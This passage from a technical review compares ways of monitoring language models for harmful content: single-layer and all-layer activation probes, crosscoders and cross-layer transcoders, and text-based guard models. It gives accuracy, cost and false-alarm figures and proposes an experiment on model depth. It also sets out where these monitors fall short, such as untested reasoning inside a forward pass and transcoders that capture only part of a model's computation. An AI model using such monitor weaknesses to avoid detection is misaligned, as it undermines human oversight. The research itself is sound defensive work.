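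$$s_i = \tanh(u \cdot x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad v = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

The embedding and each layer have their own vector $u$ for choosing tokens, and one more vector is used to choose among layers. For a model with $L$ layers and a stream of $d$ numbers, these vectors have $(L+2)d$ weights in total, or 107,520 on Qwen2.5-7B. Nearly all of these weights are for choosing tokens. A small final classifier adds to this total.

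They ran the probes on Llama 3.2 3B and compared them with the usual setup, in which a separate guard model reads each prompt first. The F1 scores are for detecting toxic prompts in the ToxicChat dataset.

| Monitor | Weights added | F1 | Time per prompt | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 26 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Fixed average or maximum over tokens and layers | 3,000 | 73.5 | 30 ms | 6.5 GB |
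| Learned weights | 100,000 | 80.5 | 31 ms | 6.7 GB |
| Self-attention over tokens and layers | 35 million | 84.5 | 40 ms | 7.0 GB |
| Separate 7-billion-parameter guard model | 7 billion | not comparable | 100 ms | 21.1 GB |

The learned versions also beat the fixed one on two larger models. But the paper includes no probe that chooses tokens the same way at just one layer, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from reading several layers.

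The learned layer weights were spread over layers 17 to 28 for toxic prompts and concentrated on the embedding and the last two layers for harmless ones. Meyoyan and Del Corro take this as a sign that safety information is distributed over the layers. It could equally mean that the upper layers all contain much the same information, in which case the probe would lose little by reading only one of them.

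### Gemini's single-layer probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one fixed layer near the middle of the model, at every token of the prompt. The researchers worked on how to combine the tokens and did not change the layer.

A linear probe that averaged over all tokens had a weighted error of 6.2% on the test data, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counting most. The selected design computes an average with learned weights within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest average. This keeps a short harmful passage from being averaged away in a long prompt, and it lowered the error to 2.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text itself, had an error of 2.0%.

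In this study, making better use of tokens more than halved the error with information from only one layer. The study didn't test a probe that reads all layers, which might have done even better.

### What more layers cost

Running an all-layer probe takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it takes two operations per weight for each token. On Qwen2.5-72B, with 80 layers and a stream of 8,192 numbers, that is about 1.3 million operations, compared with about 145 billion for the model's own forward pass. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion. The probe also doesn't need to store the layers' states, because it can add each layer's part of the score to a running total as soon as the model computes that layer.

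Training takes more resources because developers often save the activations so that they can try many probes. For a million-token prompt, one layer of Qwen2.5-72B produces about 16 GB of activations at 16 bits per number, and all 80 layers produce 1.3 TB. Kramár and colleagues found that training on such long prompts took 22 times the resources of training on short ones, even with a single layer, because the activations no longer fit in their processors' memory.

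The biggest drawback of probing many layers together may be the need for more labeled examples. A developer with a few hundred examples of a new kind of harm would probably get a better detector by training a probe on one layer than on the joined states of many layers, unless they compress those states first.

### Tracking one feature across layers

All these probes need labelled examples of the behaviour. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024 and 2025, are trained to find recurring features in a model's activations without labels. Both build on the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features in a large dictionary.

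If each layer has its own dictionary, a feature that stays in the residual stream for 20 layers may appear as 20 unrelated entries. A crosscoder uses one dictionary for all layers. It computes the feature activities $f$ from all the states together and uses them to rebuild every state:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_\ell E_\ell h_\ell + b\Bigr), \qquad \hat{h}_\ell = D_\ell f + c_\ell$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has its own column in every matrix $D_\ell$, so the same feature can have a different direction in each layer. The lengths of its columns show in which layers the feature is strong.

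A cross-layer transcoder addresses more directly how layers share work. It reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts what the feed-forward steps in that layer and later ones will add. If ten layers all strengthen "New York", one feature can represent their combined contribution.

These tools take a lot of compute to train. On Qwen2.5-7B, each crosscoder feature needs 100,352 weights to read the layers' activations and another 100,352 to reconstruct them. A dictionary of 50,000 features would have about 10 billion weights, more than the model has.

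Cross-layer transcoders capture only part of a model's computation. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, a model whose feed-forward steps had been replaced by a cross-layer transcoder chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The missing part could include whatever a monitor is meant to detect. For now, these tools seem better suited to studying how a behaviour spreads over layers than to raising alarms.

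### Reading the text instead

A text monitor doesn't require choosing a layer. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared probes with text monitors on responses written by Qwen2.5-32B. The probes read layer 48 of 64. One text monitor was a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on the same kind of data, and the other was Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter model built for monitoring text. The last three columns of the table are for monitors that checked each response as Qwen2.5-32B wrote it.

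| Monitor | AUROC on full responses | Harmful responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Median point of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.982 | 91% | 8.1% | 29% of the way through |
| Probe, rolling average | 0.971 | 91% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Trained text monitor | 0.995 | 58% | 16.3% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95% | 5.8% | 3% |

Text monitors were more accurate on complete responses. While the model was still writing, the rolling probe caught nearly as many harmful responses as Qwen3Guard with less than a third of the false alarms, but it raised its alarms later. The study doesn't include an all-layer probe, so it can't show whether reading more layers would have matched the text monitors' accuracy on complete responses.

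Probes and text monitors also make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their all-layer probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a text classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. Kramár and colleagues got a similar benefit from a single-layer probe by sending only the uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty in these error estimates was large.

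The comparisons above all test probes on harm that appears in the text. None of them tests probes on reasoning that stays inside a forward pass, where a probe on several layers might be most useful.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out what extra layers add, researchers would first have to compare probes that differ only in how many layers they read. One probe would read the best single layer, chosen on validation data, another a handful of layers, and a third all of them. The model, tokens, training examples, loss and rule for combining token scores should stay the same. Joining the states of several layers also gives a probe more weights, so a further version should compress the joined states to the size of one layer before training. If the all-layer probe still did better than the single-layer probe, the extra layers would have to contain information that the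 best single layer lacks or holds in a less usable form.

To test the effect of depth, they would repeat this on models with, say, 16, 32 and 64 layers, trained on the same data. Adding layers at a fixed width also adds parameters, so they would need a second series that makes the deeper models narrower to keep the parameter count the same. The tests should include types of deception or harm that are missing from the probes' training data, and some that the model can work out only in its upper layers.

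If depth makes single-layer monitoring harder, the performance gap between a monitor that reads the best single layer and one that reads all layers should widen from 16 to 64 layers in both series. In Wu and Wei's results, the gap shrank as models grew, but their models also became wider, and their two probes read different tokens.
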